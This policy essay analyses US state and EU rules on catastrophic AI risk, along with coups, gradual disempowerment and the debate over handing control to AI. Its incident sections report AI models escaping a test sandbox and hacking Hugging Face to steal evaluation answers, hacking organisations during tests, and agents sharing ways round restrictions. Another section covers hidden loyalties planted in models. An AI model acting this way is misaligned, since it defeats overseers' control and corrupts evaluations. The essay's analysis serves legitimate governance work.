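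In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. According to The Next Web, they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to their own evaluation.

Developers therefore need controls that hold even when a model acts against its developer, such as isolated computers and independent monitoring. These controls resemble defences against a hostile intruder more than ordinary quality control. The state laws partly reflect this by requiring large developers' frameworks to cover the risk that a model will circumvent oversight during internal use. They also require developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them to get round their controls.

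### Duties on developers

The state laws also go beyond component failure by treating the developer as an institution that might be careless or dishonest. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They may not make materially false statements about the risks, and they must send the state regular summaries of risks from their internal use of models.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
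|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

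New York's position partly reflects how legislators amended the RAISE Act. They replaced much of the text with California's but kept several provisions of their own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The New York State Senate's version gives supervision to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further reporting rules.

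Whistleblower protection matters because employees may be the only people who know that a company has ignored its own test results. California and Illinois limit it to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learned that a customer planned to misuse a model would have to rely on general employment law.

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must have access to unredacted documents. The developer then publishes a redacted report. An independent audit is stronger than self-assessment, but the developer still sets the thresholds in its framework and chooses the safeguards. An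 auditor could therefore confirm that a company followed its plan even if the plan was weak, as with an ISO management standard.

These duties apply to a developer that fails to prevent a disaster, rather than one that deliberately uses a working model against people. If a company's executives closely directed a model's cyberattack, the attack would not match the cause in the definition, which requires an absence of meaningful human oversight. Ordinary criminal law would cover the executives. New York and Illinois define a "person", and therefore a developer, as an individual or a nongovernmental body, so a government laboratory that trained its own frontier model would seem to have no duties under either law.

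The three laws offer little to people harmed by a model. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. The states will instead publish anonymised yearly summaries, which may help researchers but won't show a victim which company was responsible.

### Detaining opponents with a model that works

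Suppose a parliament makes it a crime to belong to an opposition movement. The interior ministry uses a frontier model to search messages and records of donations and travel, and the model correctly identifies 20,000 members. Officials check every name, and police detain all 20,000 as the new law allows.

The American definitions would not cover this case. Detention is neither death nor serious injury, and the state has not destroyed or taken $1 billion in property. Arrests over several months may not count as a single incident. Even if police tortured 60 of the detainees in one night, the harm would not have one of the required causes, because the model did not help with a weapon or evade control, and officials supervised its work. Removing the supervision would change little, because unlawful imprisonment is not among the listed crimes. If the state were the US federal government, the exclusion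 for lawful activity would be another obstacle, but the case would fall outside the definition even without that exclusion.

The EU's definition could cover a ministry that uses a model to read a whole country's messages and detain opponents, because mass detention harms fundamental rights and the model makes that harm possible at scale. But this danger isn't one of the four risks that the code always requires developers to assess. Harmful manipulation, one of the four, does not fit because the ministry is reading people's views, not trying to change them. A developer might identify the danger under the code's wider examples, such as privacy or the concentration of power. If the ministry said it was acting for national security, the Act would not apply to its own use of the system, although the developer would presumably keep its duties for the model.

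The case does not clearly fit any category in the *International AI Safety Report* either. The ministry isn't using the model for fraud, manipulation, hacking or weapons, and nothing has malfunctioned. The report's discussion of human autonomy concerns people who rely too heavily on AI, not people in prison. The harm would occur even if the model made no errors, so better alignment would not prevent it.

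Defenders of narrow definitions can again point to constitutions and criminal law, and argue that a catastrophic-risk law covering every grave wrong would lose its focus. SB 53 states that its duties apply in addition to those under other laws. AI companies are also poorly placed to judge governments, and they may not see what a customer does. Anthropic, for example, could not see what the Department of Defense did.

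SB 53 requires developers to publish the "generally applicable" restrictions on a model's use. That would not obviously include special terms for one government customer, like the ones Anthropic gave the Department. A duty to disclose such exceptions, with redactions for real secrets, would not require a company to predict repression, because it knows what its contracts permit. Some researchers go further and propose treating an illegitimate seizure of power as a catastrophic risk in its own right.

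### The EU inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first reported test of the EU's rules on systemic risk concerns loss of control. Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic said its models had hacked into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Foo reported on 31 July that the Commission was in talks with both companies (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

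Developers' duties took effect in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as Tech Policy Press explains. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies, and that the Commission could interview company staff and had launched a whistleblower tool.

In September the EU said it was also "looking into" an incident on DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers. Thousands of OpenAI agents had left about 18,000 messages there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*. They used the site to exchange answers to test questions and ways to get around their restrictions.

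In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the earlier hacks. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, recounts that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said without naming the companies that such requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

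Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The companies' best defence may be the Act's research exemption. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Lawyers told Euronews that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents, because both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

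The Act gives some support to the Commission's side. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Under Commission guidelines, a model's life starts with its main training run. The Next Web describes one of the OpenAI models as the company's flagship. If OpenAI had already released that model in the EU, later tests of it took place after it reached the market.

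The lawyers' reading seems the stronger one for a model that nobody outside the company could yet use. Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned tests of a system's intended purpose outside a laboratory. A laboratory test does not become such a test when its agents escape and reach real companies, as they did here.

If that reading prevails, the Act's product-safety origins will have left a gap in its rules on catastrophic risk too. Regulation of a toaster can reasonably start when it goes on sale, because an unsold toaster cannot hurt the public, but an AI model with internet access can do harm before its release. Other laws, including those against hacking, would still apply, but hacking laws were written mainly for people who break into computers on purpose.

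SB 53 explicitly covers internal use, but it may not have required either company to report its incident. The hacks resembled two of the listed causes, an unsupervised cyberattack and a model evading control, but there is no report that they killed or injured anyone or caused $1 billion in damage. The only other possible basis for a required report is deception, which counts if a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer, outside a test designed to elicit them, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's case might qualify, since its models broke out to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic's seems less likely to, because attacking the wrong target during a hacking test does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone.

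## Seizure of power and gradual loss of influence as catastrophic risks

The American states' definitions of catastrophe would not cover a government that used a correctly functioning AI model to help jail 20,000 opponents. Several researchers argue that catastrophic-risk rules should also cover institutions. A small group might use AI to seize a country, or governments and companies might gradually stop needing the public. Either change could be very hard to reverse.

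### Replacing the people rulers depend on

People who seize power have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to run the ministries, any of whom could refuse, leak the plan or change sides. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes three ways AI could remove that check.

The most direct way AI could help someone seize power is by replacing soldiers and officials. If AI systems take over much of their work, and developers build those systems to obey whoever heads the institution, a president who ignored an election result would need far fewer people to go along with it.

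Systems may also carry hidden loyalties. A company's chief executive, or a few engineers, could train a model to serve them secretly while behaving normally in tests. If that model then helped to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on, and an army that bought one years later would unknowingly install the loyalty too. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said Claude already wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September. Nothing suggests that anyone has planted a loyalty there, but one is less likely to be noticed when fewer people work on the code.

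The remaining danger is that a handful of people in a company or government might have exclusive access to the strongest systems for some months. They could use them for planning, hacking or weapons design while courts, legislators and rival agencies had only older models.

The weakest premise is that AI could replace enough people soon enough. Software can identify a demonstrator, but officers still have to make the arrest, and the policing platform in Xinjiang relied on a large number of them. Partial replacement might be enough, though, since it is easier to find 5,000 loyal people than 100,000. A plotter would also have to trust the AI, because if the systems had goals of their own, the coup would have removed the people who might have stopped them. That risk should worry a plotter, but it doesn't make anyone else safer.

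A hidden loyalty is also hard to classify as either component failure or misuse. The army that bought the model would see a component failure, but the model is doing what the person who planted the loyalty intended.

### States and markets that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anyone plotting to seize power. It argues that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work, so they have to keep workers alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. If AI does the work instead, that dependence disappears and people's deliberate control weakens.

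In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Most production is therefore done by people and serves people. A company that gives its work to AI because its competitors have done so cuts the wages that households spend. Expectations speed up this shift to AI, because a student who thinks software will soon do a job has less reason to train for it.

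Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live well on dividends or a basic income but have little say over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Governments depend on people in three main ways. They need taxes from people's work, which gives them a reason to educate citizens and help them prosper. They need police and soldiers, who can refuse an order to shoot. They also need officials and judges, who can use some discretion in applying a harsh law. AI could reduce all three kinds of dependence. Governments would then resemble "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and have less need to listen to their citizens. The changes would also reinforce one another, since companies that grew rich from AI could lobby against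 limits on it.

This argument's weakest premise is that needing people's work does more than elections to make governments serve them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. These examples suggest that the danger is greatest where courts and elections are already weak. They are weaker evidence about a world where almost nobody's work is needed, because no country has been in that position.

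Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them, interpret it, organise and fight back, which may slow, split or reverse a trend. Hungary offers some support for this. The banned Pride march went ahead and the governing party lost the next election, though voters had many other reasons to remove it.

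Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect competition to displace those who refuse to automate. They also warn that an AI-equipped security service might stop protests before they began. If so, opposition works best early, while police forces are still staffed by humans. Jedlička predicts that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

### Smaller harms that add up

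In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks of human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. A decisive risk arrives in a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up from less severe harms that weaken a society's resilience until a further shock makes it collapse. Jedlička summarises the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario as manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and violations of rights.

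Most of these harms already appear in national AI strategies as separate entries. Kasirzadeh adds the claim that they interact. For example, people who distrust official information are harder to protect in a pandemic, and people who have lost their jobs may be easier to manipulate. Her weakest premise is that the harms combine faster than societies repair them. Courts in Kenya and the Netherlands stopped or limited harmful systems, but slowly and one at a time, so these cases offer evidence both for and against it.

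Kyle Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* develops the idea of structural risk that Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced. Kilian distinguishes social conditions that exist before a system is deployed, such as an arms race, from features of the AI itself, such as opacity, and from feedback loops between the two. Dobbe's example of crime-prediction software fits the feedback category, since biased arrests become the data for the next version.

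Kilian's framework explains such cases well but is less helpful in deciding who should act. If every cause influences every other, a regulator has no obvious place to start. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) meets a similar difficulty in risk management. It finds no single agent or defining event in a gradual loss of control, so much of risk management has to address the later effects, for instance by making sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs. That task belongs more to tax and welfare policy than to a law on AI models.

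### The case for narrow definitions

One good reason to keep seizure of power and gradual loss of influence out of catastrophic-risk laws is that they are hard to measure. Investigators can count deaths after an attack, but they have no agreed unit for a population's influence over its government. Labour's share of GDP would reflect part of the economic change, but not whether a parliament still made its own decisions.

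Legitimacy is also politically contested. Hungary's elected parliament passed the rules against the Pride march, and the EU's Court of Justice did not rule the underlying law unlawful until ten months after the 2025 march. In the meantime, a developer with a legal duty to prevent illegitimate uses of power would have had to take sides. Some critics would also distrust the developer's motives, because a law that made AI companies guardians against tyranny would serve their leaders' interests. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe.

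Constitutions exist to restrain rulers, and judges have more experience and authority in doing so than a company's safety team. Widening the definition of catastrophic risk to include seizure of power could also lose votes, because legislators who would regulate AI help with pathogens may balk at a bill that treats their own government as a threat. California's SB 53 already excludes lawful federal activity. Under a wider definition, a small enforcement office would have to divide its time between bioweapons and questions about political power.

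These objections seem strong against a general duty on developers to prevent gradual disempowerment, but they are much weaker against a few specific duties aimed at coups. Developers can test a model for hidden loyalties and log who uses an unreleased system without taking a position on the politics of a country such as Hungary. These checks would also help against loss of control, because a model with a hidden loyalty and a model with secret goals both have to deceive their testers. The constitutional argument is also weaker here because a successful coup could disable the courts that are supposed to provide the remedy.

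### Do AI safety and AI ethics study different risks?

The argument over definitions partly follows a split between two research fields. AI ethics researchers have mostly studied injustice and existing harms, while AI safety researchers have mostly tried to anticipate dangers from more capable systems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences, laboratories and individual researchers.

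A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns.

| Relationship to the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Disengagement | 95.4% of those scored |
| Coexistence, with separate agendas | 72 papers |
| Constructive work across the divide | 59 papers |
| Attempts to discredit the other side | 32 papers |

The 95.4% figure is a better measure of how often papers fail to mention the other field than of hostility toward it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper gets the lowest score simply for never mentioning the other field. A narrow study of a fairness metric would get that score, and so would a study of how models store facts. Open attacks were rare and more common in ethics papers, while safety papers were more likely to connect the two fields.

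Researchers in the two fields share concerns about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance, but they talk to each other less than this overlap would suggest. One of the study's researchers sorted the papers by risk using only titles and abstracts, so this sorting may miss concerns raised only in the full text.

Abuse of power is a natural subject for both AI ethics and AI safety research. Ethics researchers have documented how welfare agencies and police forces harm people with current systems, while the papers on coups and disempowerment examine what similar institutions could do with much more capable ones. A safety researcher who wants to know whether officials will challenge a machine's output could learn a good deal from the Telangana ration card case.

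### What developers tell their models

Some developers have adopted the coup argument in documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids Claude to help any person or group seize an extreme and illegitimate degree of control over society. Its reasoning closely resembles Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's. Seizures of power have needed many people's cooperation, so Claude should refuse to help, as one of those people might, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone gains power through a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly.

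OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in 2025, prohibits the company's models from ever facilitating harms such as persecution and mass surveillance. It also prohibits uses that erode participation in civic life. As written, these rules cover a ministry that uses a model to search for members of an opposition party.

In practice they have three limits. First, the company writes the rules, interprets them and can change them. Second, Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Third, a model has information only about its own part of a task. A ministry could divide its search into thousands of routine requests to match a name with an address, none of which looks like repression.

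Rules for outside customers also do little to restrain a developer's own staff, who may have access to stronger models with fewer restrictions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies to apply the rules internally, monitor high-stakes uses, let outsiders audit models for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several bodies that can check one another. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes similar measures, including policies on who inside a company may use a system and for what.

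The American state laws require summaries of internal-use risks, but these would generally leave out a plan by executives to use a model against their own government. Extending the summaries to cover privileged access would be a small change.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In autumn 2026, AI companies quarrelled publicly over who should hold power. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry shared a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the main force in society. He said people held this view because they thought the outcome inevitable, whether or not they thought it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball later published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as a personal view.

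Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an unnamed employee of a large AI laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome but thought it much better than everyone dying.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if they make worse ones. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

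Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) describes Amodei's distinction between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Everyone in this argument has a commercial interest, since Anthropic had listed its shares the week before and its rivals are automating much the same work.

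Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's earlier writing can reasonably be read as supporting a handover, and cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours one. This is a single writer's figure, so it warrants caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, is more concerned that the companies reject a handover without a workable alternative. Mowshowitz thinks the only way to avoid a handover without doing something at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI.

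Amodei's distinction is useful for cars and drugs but does not hold for government, because governing consists largely of tasks. Deciding whether a household keeps its ration card is one such task, and software can complete all of it. When officials in Telangana deferred to software in such cases, no minister had announced a handover, and the elected government was still in office.

### Which humans, and who checks them?

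Three governments also called for human control in November. When Chinese and American leaders met in Shenzhen on the 19th, Xi Jinping urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, while President Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out a plan for an international agreement on the 30th (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

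| Government | What it wants | Humans in control | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Humans always keep control of AI systems | "Elected governments serving the public" | Independent experts, who would check developers |
| China | AI stays under human control | Not specified | Nobody named |
| United States | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | Not specified | Nobody named |

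Britain's response is the fullest. Its four proposed guardrails would let people detect and correct AI that goes wrong, require developers to report risks and incidents, let independent experts check developers, and keep AI "out of the hands of bad actors". The immediate worry was loss of control. Burnham read MPs a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute warned that companies now use AI to build their next models (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

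These guardrails deal with faulty systems, careless companies and outsiders, but none checks the elected government itself. The statement mentions the Department for Work and Pensions, for example, as the victim of a recent cyberattack that AI tools may have helped, but the department also uses software to select benefit claims for fraud checks. In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported that an internal department analysis, released under freedom of information law, had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Expert inspections of Anthropic would not provide a remedy for a claimant whom the software wrongly selected.

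*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither the US nor China has explained how their understanding will work. It could still be valuable if it prevented software from launching an attack by mistake. But an officer could order drones to fire on a crowd without violating it, because a human would be taking part in the decision.

In the worst case in *AI-Enabled Coups*, one person would control every AI system, which would fully meet a requirement for human control. A rule to prevent this would have to require several people to approve the most dangerous uses and let a court or parliamentary committee outside the chain of command read the logs.
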